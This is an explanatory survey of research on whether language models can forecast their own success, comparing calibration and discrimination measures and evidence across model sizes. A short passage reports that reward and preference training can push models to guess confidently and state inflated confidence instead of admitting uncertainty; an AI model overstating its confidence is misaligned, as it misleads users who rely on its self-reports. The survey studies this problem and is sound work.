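# Whether language models get better at predicting their own success with scale and reasoning training

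## What it means for a language model to predict its own success

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one piece at a time. People use these models to answer questions, write software and carry out long series of commands on a computer. Before a model starts a task, a user can ask it how likely it is to succeed. An accurate answer helps the user decide whether to let the model try, give the task to a stronger model or do the work by hand. It is most useful when a failed attempt would waste resources or do harm. Researchers study these self-assessments as calibration, self-knowledge and metacognition, a term from psychology for how people judge their own thinking.

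Suppose a model receives a coding task, puts its chance of success at 80%, and then writes a program that fails its tests. The failure does not show that the forecast was wrong, because an 80% forecast allows for failure one time in five. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%.

Checking a forecast of 80% takes many outcomes. An experimenter can gather all the tasks to which the model gave 80% and count how many it solved, or run the same task repeatedly. Repeated attempts differ because models normally choose their words partly at random. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) used the second method in *Blind Spots*, with tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a terminal. On one task, two models both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2, a large model, solved it in 26 of 32 attempts, or 81%. Qwen3.5-9B, a model small enough for a consumer device, never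 solved it. A forecast concerns a particular model on a particular task, so 88% could be nearly right for GLM-5.2 and far too high for Qwen3.5-9B.

A model's forecasts can match its success rate across many tasks and still be wrong for each task. For example, a model might give itself an 80% chance on each of a hundred tasks, when it always solves eighty of them and never solves the other twenty. Its forecasts are calibrated because they match its overall success rate, but the true chance on each task is either 100% or 0%, and the forecasts don't distinguish the tasks it can solve from those it can't. Repeated attempts at each task would reveal this, but they take a lot of compute. Many studies record only one outcome per task, so they can check forecasts only across groups of tasks.

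### Before the attempt and after it

An advance forecast is a model's estimate, before it attempts a task, of the probability that it will succeed, written P(success | task), where the bar means "given". After-the-fact confidence is its estimate of the probability that an answer it has already produced is correct, written P(correct | task, reasoning, answer). *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that an advance forecast should be judged against the model's success rate over repeated attempts, and after-the-fact confidence against whether that one answer is correct.

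Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that once an answer exists, it is either right or wrong, and any remaining uncertainty arises because the predictor lacks the information or computing time to find out which.

If a model solves a task in six attempts out of ten, the best possible forecast before an attempt is 60%, and it is the same for all ten because nothing yet distinguishes them. Confidence estimated after an attempt can use everything that was available to the forecast, plus the work itself. An attempt with a dropped minus sign deserves perhaps 5%, while one in which the model ran its own tests and they passed deserves 95%. An ideal judge's later estimates would still average 60% over all the attempts the model might make.

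A model that has finished an attempt has more information than it had beforehand, but it may not judge its success any better. Forecasting requires the model to estimate its own abilities from a description of the task, whereas after-the-fact confidence requires it to check its work. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, ask for confidence before the answer so that it reflects whether the model can answer rather than whether it can verify. In another task from Suvarna and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B forecast an 18% chance of success and solved the task once in 32 attempts. The forecast was too high, but it correctly put failure as more likely than success. When the same model then marked its finished attempts, it passed 31 of the 32. A study that measured only after-the-fact confidence would have found that the model had almost no sense of its failures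 on this task, and would have missed that its forecast was fairly sensible.

The distinction matters for reading the literature because most of it concerns after-the-fact confidence, as Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) note in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*. Papers also use different terms for confidence before an attempt. Barkan and colleagues call it "in-advance" confidence, Suvarna and colleagues call it "prospective" confidence, and Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, borrows "feeling of knowing" from memory research. Some estimates fall between the two kinds. On a long task, an experimenter can ask for a new estimate after every step, when the model has done part of the work. A model that reasons at length in private may also have solved a short task before it outputs its "forecast".

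### Four ways to obtain confidence

One measure of a language model's confidence in an answer is the probability it assigns to that answer. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" can therefore serve as the model's confidence in option B, with no extra computation. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early and influential study from the AI company Anthropic, explains why this depends on the format. If the model answers freely, "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer, but the probability is split between them. Each wording may then have a low probability even when nearly everything the model could write means the same thing. Longer answers also require combining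 many token probabilities into one number, and *I-CALM* (2026) warns that the result varies with the method and the length of the answer.

Damani and colleagues observe that a model usually reaches its answer during its reasoning, then copies it into the final line. The tokens in that line therefore get high probabilities whether the answer is right or wrong.

Some variants avoid the problem of wording. An experimenter can show the model a proposed answer and measure the probability it gives to the word "True", or can sample several answers and measure how far they agree in meaning. Agreement can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. All these measures apply to answers that the model has produced or is about to produce, so we learn little from them about a forecast that it could give from the task alone.

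Researchers can add a new output to the network and train it to predict success. Kadavath and colleagues trained one to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question, before the model answers it. They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were correct, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know", so training pushes the output towards two-thirds. A linear probe, a related method that takes less compute, leaves the model unchanged and computes a weighted sum of its internal activations.

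The result is a forecast made before the model answers, but it requires access to the model's internals. It is also hard to tell what such an output has learned. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, caution that a probe may pick up surface features of the question, such as its vocabulary, that correlate with difficulty. Yax and colleagues suggest that a trained output may track how consistently the model would answer rather than how often it would be right. The training labels also need care, because a high success rate does not always reflect knowledge. Asked for any composite number between 1 and 100, a program that picks at random succeeds about three times in four, so its P(IK) should be about 75%.

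The simplest method is to ask the model how likely it is to succeed. Kale presents a problem, tells the model not to solve it, and asks for a percentage. This works with commercial models whose internals are closed, and it gives users a readable answer. But the answer is generated text and can change with the phrasing of the request. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a decision to answer or pass. The three formats did not rank the questions in much the same order, as they should have if they all expressed one stable quantity.

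Researchers also disagree about what a model's stated confidence expresses. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that confidence stated after an answer reflects how likely the model is to stick with the answer more than how likely the answer is to be right. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes two possible sources of the stated confidence. It may repeat the strength of the signal that selected the answer, or it may come from a separate evaluation. Only a separate evaluation could flag a mistake the model has just made.

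Instead of asking a model for a number, an experimenter can let it choose whether to attempt a task or decline. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points, and declining scores 0. With confidence c, the expected score from answering is c − λ(1 − c), which is at least zero when c ≥ λ/(1 + λ). Answering therefore breaks even at 50% confidence when the penalty is 1 point, and at 80% when it is 4. Barkan and colleagues have the model decide before it attempts the task. They offer it a contract that pays a dollar for success and costs a dollar for failure, so the break-even point is again 50%.

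A choice, such as whether to answer or decline, shows how a model uses its confidence, but each choice gives only a yes or a no. It also depends on more than confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) describes declining as a process in which the model compares its internal confidence with a threshold. A model with high confidence and a high threshold can therefore make the same choices as one with low confidence and a low threshold. A model with a strong tendency to answer may never decline, whatever confidence it would state as a percentage.

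A report that some model's "confidence has improved" therefore means little until it specifies when the experimenter obtained the confidence, and by which method.

### How developers make a model

Developers usually train a model in stages, and each stage could change how the model assesses itself. First, in **pretraining**, the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and hasn't been specifically trained to answer questions. **Instruction tuning** then trains it on requests paired with good responses, so that it learns to reply to a request instead of continuing it.

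**Preference training** adjusts the model towards responses that people like better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes it, paid annotators rank different outputs, and the developers combine the rankings to build a reward model, a second network that scores responses as the annotators would. Reinforcement learning, which means training by trial and reward, then makes high-scoring responses more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the preferences directly, without a reward model.

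**Reinforcement learning for reasoning** produces what developers call reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. The training uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. In the version that Finlay and colleagues describe, the model attempts each problem several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score better than the rest of the group. When the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, the method is correctness-only reinforcement learning, often called RLVR.

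Developers usually follow this order, but they can skip stages. Damani and colleagues, for instance, begin reinforcement learning directly from a base model. This is a cleaner experiment than comparing two commercial products, which may differ at every stage.

"Scale" can refer to the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the network), the quantity of training text, or the computing power used in training, which grows with both. Kadavath and colleagues compared models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters, all pretrained on 850 billion tokens, so parameters and computing power rose together while the data stayed fixed. When people discuss commercial models, they often use "scale" to mean just a later generation. Barkan and colleagues reasonably order the models within each company's family by their scores on tests of general ability. But a newer model usually differs from its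 predecessor in its data and later training as well as its size, so differences in their results can't be attributed to size alone. Letting a finished model reason for longer also uses more computing power and may help it solve more tasks, but the model itself stays the same.

### Two expectations

One might expect a model's self-assessment to improve along with its other abilities. Barkan and colleagues expected newer and more capable models to do substantially better in their experiments, and thought reasoning training would encourage calibrated confidence and course correction. Kadavath and colleagues mention the common intuition that checking an answer is easier than producing one, which would let a capable model judge its own work well. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue on theoretical grounds that one kind of miscalibration should be small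 after pretraining, because the training objective penalises probabilities that fail to match the text.

There is also reason to expect the opposite, because the later stages of training can reward confident guessing. Kalai and colleagues compare a model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Guessing can only help, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that says "I don't know" when it is unsure. Damani and colleagues similarly criticize correctness-only reinforcement learning, which rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer and treats an admission of ignorance as an error. Preference training can also favor confidence over accuracy. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), annotators often prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones, and the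 reward model learns this preference. *The Polite Liar* (2025) adds that raters who must choose between a hedged but accurate answer and a confident but slightly wrong one often pick the confident one.

These arguments do not all concern the same kind of confidence. The argument from pretraining is about the probabilities a model assigns to text, and it does not easily extend to the percentage a model writes when asked how likely it is to succeed at a task it has not yet tried. Preference training acts on the wording of responses, so it could inflate stated confidence directly. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness encourages guessing, but the reward ignores any forecast the model makes. If a model has a 20% chance of success, its guess receives the same reward whether it forecast 20% or 90%. If such training makes advance forecasts worse, it must therefore do so as a side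 effect.

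## Measuring self-assessment apart from accuracy

When a model solves more tasks than its predecessor, its self-assessment scores often improve too, even if it has become no better at predicting which tasks it will fail. Three hypothetical models show why. Model A forecasts a 0.8 chance of success on every task and solves 50% of them. Model B makes the same forecasts but solves 75%. Model C solves 50% overall, like A, but forecasts 0.9 on one half of the tasks, of which it solves 80%, and 0.7 on the other half, of which it solves 20%.

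In the formulas below, n is the number of tasks, pᵢ is the forecast for task i, and yᵢ is 1 if the model solved that task and 0 if it failed. The same formulas work for confidence stated after answering, where yᵢ is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong.

### Four measures

Overconfidence is the mean forecast minus the success rate:

overconfidence = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)

Barkan and colleagues use this measure for advance forecasts, and *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of commercial models, calls it the "calibration gap". The gap is 0.30 for A and C and 0.05 for B. A negative value means underconfidence. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a model that is very overconfident on hard tasks and very underconfident on easy ones can score zero.

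To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), an experimenter sorts the forecasts into bins of similar value, finds the gap between the mean forecast and the success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/n) |p̄ₖ − ȳₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of tasks in bin k, p̄ₖ is their mean forecast, and ȳₖ is their success rate. A scores 0.30 and B scores 0.05. C's two gaps, 0.1 and 0.5, also average 0.30.

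Errors can still cancel inside a bin. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.71 on tasks that it solves 90% of the time, and 0.79 on equally many that it solves 60% of the time. Its ECE is zero with bins 0.1 wide but 0.19 with bins 0.05 wide. Language models also use so few confidence values that most bins hold little or no data. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, had six models answer questions and then state their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of the questions, and was right on 79% of those.

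The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

With a forecast of 0.8, each success adds 0.04 to the sum and each failure adds 0.64. A averages 0.34, and B averages 0.19 because it fails less often. C scores 0.29. If the true chance of success on a task is q, a forecast of p has an expected score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest when p equals q. A model therefore gets its best expected score by stating the true chance. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

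AUROC measures discrimination. If p⁺ is the forecast for a randomly chosen success and p⁻ the forecast for a randomly chosen failure, then, as *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) writes it for confidence in answers,

AUROC = P(p⁺ > p⁻) + ½ P(p⁺ = p⁻)

For C, 80% of the successes and 20% of the failures have a forecast of 0.9. A random success has a higher forecast than a random failure with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the same forecast with probability 0.32. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. For A and B, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

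| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 or 0.7 |
| Success rate | 50% | 75% | 50% (80% or 20%) |
| Overconfidence | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| ECE | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Brier score | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

B makes the same forecasts as A, but its success rate is closer to the 80% it always states. If B were a larger successor to A, three of the four measures would therefore show better self-assessment, even though only accuracy had changed. The change helps a user who takes the 80% at face value, but it doesn't help anyone decide which tasks to give the model. C's forecasts do help with that, since a user who gives it only the tasks it rates at 0.9 will see it succeed four times in five. Yet C has the same overconfidence and ECE as A.

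Researchers disagree about how much discrimination matters when the stated probabilities are wrong. Servajean and Servajean (2026) point out in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* that a model that gave 100% to every success and 99% to every failure would have a perfect AUROC, yet would badly mislead anyone who believed the 99%. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, consider AUROC less useful than calibration once a model is in use. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, note that developers can often repair calibration afterwards with a formula that converts stated confidence into realistic probabilities, while improving discrimination usually requires changing the model or its training. They also show mathematically that a less accurate AI can lead a person to more correct decisions than a more accurate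 one if its confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Their experiment, in which 110 people judged colored dots with an AI's advice, supported this. Discrimination is better evidence of whether models learn their own limits, because shifting all the forecasts up or down can't create it.

### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score depends on calibration, discrimination, and how often the model succeeds. A formula from weather forecasting, which *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) attributes to Murphy, separates these three influences.

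Group together all the tasks that received the same forecast pₖ. Within a group, the mean squared error is ȳₖ(1 − ȳₖ) + (pₖ − ȳₖ)², by the same algebra as for a single task. The first part is the variance of the outcomes inside the group. Averaged over all groups, it equals the overall variance ȳ(1 − ȳ), where ȳ is the overall success rate, minus the variance between the groups' success rates. So

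Brier = Σₖ (nₖ/n)(pₖ − ȳₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ/n)(ȳₖ − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

The three terms are reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Despite its name, reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the forecasts sort tasks into groups with different success rates, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the overall success rate.

| | Reliability | − Resolution | + Uncertainty | = Brier |
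|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.09 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

B's lead of 0.15 over A comes from smaller miscalibration (0.0875) and lower uncertainty (0.0625). None of it comes from resolution. C is slightly worse calibrated than A by this measure, because squaring gives extra weight to its gap of 0.5, but its higher resolution more than offsets the difference.

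*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) applied this decomposition to 12 models on 38 kinds of task. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, along with other qualities such as how much effort the task took and how pleasant it was. Confidence ratings had reasonable resolution but a high calibration error, so these models resemble C more than A. Effort ratings had better resolution and a lower calibration error. Pleasantness ratings had a fairly low calibration error, but only because they stayed close to their average.

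### Why comparisons between models mislead

A constant forecast can have an ECE of zero, as in the example of the model that gave itself 80% on each of a hundred tasks. The pleasantness result is a mild case of the same weakness. Some training methods push models towards nearly constant forecasts. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) gives an example in which an agent did household chores in a text-based simulation and stated at every step how likely the whole attempt was to succeed. Training cut the ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the reward, and the Brier score from 0.25 to between 0.044 and 0.054. But only 5.7% of the steps belonged to successful attempts, so a constant forecast of 0.057 would have had a Brier score of 0.054. Hathidara therefore attributes much of the improvement to the agent learning how rarely it succeeds, and relies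 on other measures as evidence of discrimination.

The example also shows that Brier scores shrink as success rates approach 0% or 100%. The uncertainty term is 0.25 for a model that solves half its tasks, 0.09 for one that solves 90%, and about 0.01 for one that solves 99%. Brier scores could therefore fall steeply across a series of increasingly large models even if each model only predicted its own average success rate for every task.

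AUROC avoids both of these problems but depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If every task has a true chance of exactly 50%, even a perfect advance forecast has an AUROC of 0.5, because there is nothing to rank. Model C's AUROC would also drop from 0.80 to 0.5 if it were tested only on the half of its tasks that it rates at 0.9. Medical statisticians know this effect well. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg, 2016) simulated patients whose risk followed the same rule in two populations, one less varied than the other. The AUROC was 0.92 in the more varied population and 0.88 in the less varied one, although the prediction rule was correct in both. A benchmark that mixes primary-school arithmetic with research mathematics will therefore give almost any model a high AUROC.

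Mixing questions can also hide what the confidence responds to. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) measured certainty from token probabilities in finished reasoning traces, with several traces for each question. One such measure had an AUROC of 0.80 over all the traces, but only 0.58 between right and wrong attempts at the same question. The lower figure hardly affected the overall one because 99% of the pairs compared traces from different questions. Hathidara's agent showed a similar pattern before its calibration training. Over the first three steps, its confidence separated tasks with an AUROC of 0.83, but successful from failed attempts at the same task with only 0.61. Comparing attempts at the same task tests only after-the-fact confidence, since an advance forecast should be the same for every attempt.

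Pooling several models into one AUROC makes it even harder to separate self-assessment from accuracy. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) predicted agents' success from estimates of each agent's ability and each task's difficulty. With every task set to the same difficulty, the AUROC was still 0.715, because the predictions correctly ranked strong agents as more likely to succeed than weak ones.

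Two models given the same tasks still face different tests of self-assessment, because each has to detect its own failures. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) argues that failure-detection scores cannot directly compare models for this reason. A small model may fail on many tasks that are plainly beyond it, while a large one fails mainly on tasks that look easy but contain a trap. The large model then has the harder detection problem, and a lower AUROC would not show that it is worse at self-assessment. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) describes an extreme case among image classifiers. Average precision at detecting failures, a common measure, typically peaks at the start of training, when the classifier makes the most mistakes. Very accurate models are also hard to assess because they fail so rarely. A model that solves 98% of 500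 tasks leaves only ten failures, too few for a precise AUROC.

### Baselines and matched accuracy

The simplest safeguard is to compare every model with a constant forecast set at its own success rate. The Brier score of that forecast equals the uncertainty term, so useful forecasts must score lower. All three invented models score higher: A scores 0.34 against 0.25, B 0.19 against 0.1875, and C 0.29 against 0.25. The comparison is strict because the experimenter sets the constant after seeing the results.

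C fails it only because its forecasts are too high. An experimenter could learn from a separate set of tasks that C succeeds 80% of the time when it forecasts 0.9 and 20% of the time when it forecasts 0.7, and replace the forecasts with those rates. C's Brier score would fall to 0.16, below the constant's 0.25. The same correction can only make A's and B's forecasts constant, with scores of 0.25 and 0.1875. Reporting scores before and after the correction shows whether a model lacks information about its chances of success or states them on the wrong scale.

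Another safeguard is to compare models at equal accuracy, for instance by giving the larger model harder tasks until it succeeds as often as the smaller one. A and C are equally accurate, so their uncertainty terms are equal and the difference of 0.05 in their Brier scores must come from the forecasts. Compared with A, C gains 0.09 in resolution and loses 0.04 in reliability. But matching accuracy this way means the models attempt different tasks, and the experimenter also has to keep the spread of difficulty similar.

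### Correcting for ability with signal detection theory

Psychologists face the same problem with people, whose confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones better when the task is easy. Their best-known correction comes from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how an observer tells two kinds of stimulus apart.

Suppose a model must label sentences as positive or negative in tone. In the theory, each sentence produces some amount of evidence on a single scale. Positive sentences produce more on average, but both kinds scatter in a bell curve, and the curves overlap. The model answers "positive" when the evidence exceeds a cutoff. Its sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centers of the two curves in standard deviations:

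d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of positive sentences that the model labels positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences that it labels positive. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% give a d′ of about 2.

An ideal observer would base its confidence on how far the evidence lies from the cutoff. When the two curves are far apart, most correct answers come from evidence far from the cutoff and most errors from evidence close to it, so confidence separates them easily. AUROC therefore rises with d′ even if the observer makes no better use of its evidence. Meta-d′ corrects for this. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the confidence ratings actually observed. Dividing by the real d′ gives the M-ratio:

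M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

A value of 1 means the confidence reflects all the evidence behind the answers, and a lower value means some of that evidence went unused.

Servajean and Servajean argue that researchers should use this measure for AI wherever the task allows. They gave three models three two-choice tasks: judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, whether it comes from speech or writing, and whether it is missing a "the" that was originally there. Each task used 10,000 to 20,000 sentences, and the models gave a confidence rating from 1 to 5 with each answer.

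| Task | Model | d′ | AUROC | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3.24 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 3.27 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 2.52 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 2.30 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 1.26 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
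| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 1.24 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

DeepSeek's AUROC falls from 0.80 on tone to 0.57 on the missing word, but its M-ratio hardly changes. The model was worse at the missing-word task and so had less evidence on which to base its confidence. Across the nine results, AUROC and d′ had a rank correlation of 0.9. AUROC and the M-ratio can also rank results in opposite orders, as when DeepSeek on tone has a higher AUROC than Mistral on speech and writing but a lower M-ratio. When the models did the same task, however, the two measures mostly led to the same conclusions.

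The M-ratio does not fully correct for accuracy. *Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos, 2021) analyzed data from 6,912 people and found that no measure, including the M-ratio, was independent of task performance. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures on human data and found flaws in all of them, with many depending strongly on performance. The M-ratio also suits confidence reported after an answer better than forecasts made before an attempt, because it assumes that the confidence could draw on the evidence behind the answer, and some of that evidence does not exist before the attempt.

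### Open-ended questions

The M-ratio is poorly suited to most questions that people ask language models, because those questions do not have two fixed answers. An early version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026), a study of trivia questions, used the M-ratio, but a later version dropped it. A model that answers freely does not choose between two options, so there is no hit rate or false-alarm rate from which to calculate d′. Researchers can still calculate the ratio by treating "correct" and "incorrect" as the two kinds of stimulus and confidence as the response, but d′ and meta-d′ then both come from the same table of confidence against correctness.

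Model C, for example, has high confidence in 80% of its successes (the "hit rate") and 20% of its failures (the "false-alarm rate"), which gives a d′ of 1.68. Meta-d′ is calculated from the same two numbers and is also 1.68, so the M-ratio is 1 regardless of how well C used the information available to it. With more levels of confidence, the ratio can differ from 1, but Cacioli found that the differences between models then mostly reflected the shape of their confidence distributions. The objection also applies to Dai and Wang's M-ratios, which range from 0.62 to 0.92 across six models, because they calculate both d′ and meta-d′ from confidence and correctness.

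Cacioli turned instead to a measure from information theory, adapted from *Metacognitive Information Theory*, a 2023 paper by Peter Dayan:

meta-I₂ᵣ = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H(correct) is the entropy of the outcomes, or how uncertain an observer would be about whether an answer is right before seeing the model's confidence. I(correct; confidence) is how much seeing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. The ratio of I to H is 0 for models A and B and 0.28 for C, so C's confidence removes 28% of the uncertainty about its success. The measure does not assume bell curves or require a choice between two options.

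Cacioli applied it to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two factual question sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Cacioli measured confidence after each answer as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

| Model | Correct (TriviaQA) | AUROC (TriviaQA) | meta-I₂ᵣ (TriviaQA) | meta-I₂ᵣ (Natural Questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 47.8% | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
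| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 56.0% | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.4% | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 62.7% | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

On TriviaQA, the most accurate model had the least informative confidence. Keeping only the most confident half of each model's answers raised accuracy by 26 percentage points for Llama-3-8B-Base and 17 for Gemma. But the rank correlation between accuracy and meta-I₂ᵣ was −0.80 on TriviaQA and zero on Natural Questions, and four models are too few to establish a trend. AUROC, a simpler statistic, ranked the models in the same order as meta-I₂ᵣ on both datasets.

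An earlier version of the paper reported that the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence was, with no exceptions among the four models. That finding came from faulty marking, which distorts any measure of self-assessment. The grading program often rejected correct names when they appeared inside longer sentences, which lowered the scores of wordier models. It missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. After Cacioli corrected the marking, Mistral's accuracy rose by 13 points and its confidence went from the most informative of the four to the third most informative.

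### What a study must report

Developers rarely publish even the basic figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the technical reports for nine recent model families, among them GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. Before a study can show that self-assessment improved from one model to another, it has to report:

- when each model stated its confidence, by what method and on what scale, with all three the same for every model;
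- each model's success rate, and how the researchers checked the marking;
- overconfidence with its sign, and the Brier score beside that of a constant forecast at the model's own success rate;
- AUROC for each model separately, with the number of failures, a margin of error and a description of how varied the tasks were;
- a comparison at matched accuracy, or a correction for ability that suits the type of task.

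## Model size in pretrained models

To isolate the effect of size, a developer can train models of different sizes on the same text by the same method, and test them before instruction tuning or any later stage. Any differences then come from size and the extra computing power used to train larger models. Few groups can afford this, so most of the evidence comes from a handful of model families.

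Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, compared two sizes of T5, a model trained to fill gaps in web text. They measured the probability that T5 gave to each candidate answer on multiple-choice questions. The 11-billion-parameter version chose the right answer 35.9% of the time, against 31.3% for the 3-billion version, and had a lower expected calibration error (ECE), 0.206 against 0.231. Versions with further training on question answering did better, and the larger one again had the lower ECE, 0.067 against 0.095. Without that training, T5 was poorly calibrated at both sizes, since most of its probabilities were close to 0 or 1 although most of its answers were wrong.

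### Multiple-choice questions

Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues reported that large models could be well calibrated on such questions. They tested four base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. Each question had lettered options, and the model's confidence was the probability it assigned to the letter it chose. On BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks from many researchers, ECE fell with model size in almost every case. It also fell when the prompt included five worked examples.

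Calibration was worse in BIG-bench's normal layout, where the options have no letters and the model has to write out its whole choice.

Kadavath and colleagues took MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and replaced the last of the four options with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration both fell sharply. Even the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, chose the new option too rarely, and twenty worked examples did not help. "None of the above" requires a model to decide whether each of the other options is correct, not just which one looks best. This is closer to what a model faces when a user asks an open question. The largest model did better when asked whether a single proposed answer was true or false. Its probabilities were then well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where they were too extreme.

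Larger models were both more accurate and better calibrated, but Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and ECE across the BIG-bench tasks. A model can be well calibrated on a hard task if its confidence drops along with its accuracy. If it has learned nothing about a subject and gives each of four options 25%, it will be right a quarter of the time, so its ECE is zero. On an easier subject, it might be right 90% of the time with a confidence of 99%, for an ECE of 0.09.

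In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested Pythia, a family of eight open models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. On MMLU, every size scored only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, yet expected calibration error (ECE) fell steadily as the models grew. The larger models' confidence values were lower and closer together. Zhu and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more aware of their limits. The results fit equally well with a more modest explanation, that the larger models had moved towards giving every answer about 25% confidence, which lowers ECE without separating the questions they can answer from the ones they can't.

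On ordinary text, expected calibration error (ECE) was below 0.1 at every model size and changed little. Calibration improved more clearly with size when the task was to predict the first token of a name in a Wikipedia text, and accuracy rose too. Longer training had much the same effect as greater size. In a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, ECE on ordinary text dropped early in training and then stayed low while accuracy kept rising. On MMLU, ECE kept falling until the last checkpoint, where it rose. LLaMA 2 and OPT also became better calibrated with size, but the original LLaMA did so less consistently.

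ECE can also fall when confidence stays the same and accuracy rises towards it. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) examined the confidence that small open models stated on multiple-choice questions. Median confidence stayed between 0.80 and 1.00 at every size, and ECE fell only because the larger models were right more often. The hypothetical models A and B, whose forecasts were identical, differed in the same way.

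### Why text prediction gives calibrated probabilities

Pretraining scores a model by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that a certain token comes next 70% of the time in a set of contexts that the model can't tell apart. If the model gives that token a probability of p, and we count all other tokens together, its average loss is

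loss = −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

If the true frequency is 0.7, the expected log loss, using natural logarithms, is 0.76 at p = 0.9 and reaches its minimum of 0.61 at p = 0.7. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, so training pushes each probability towards the true frequency.

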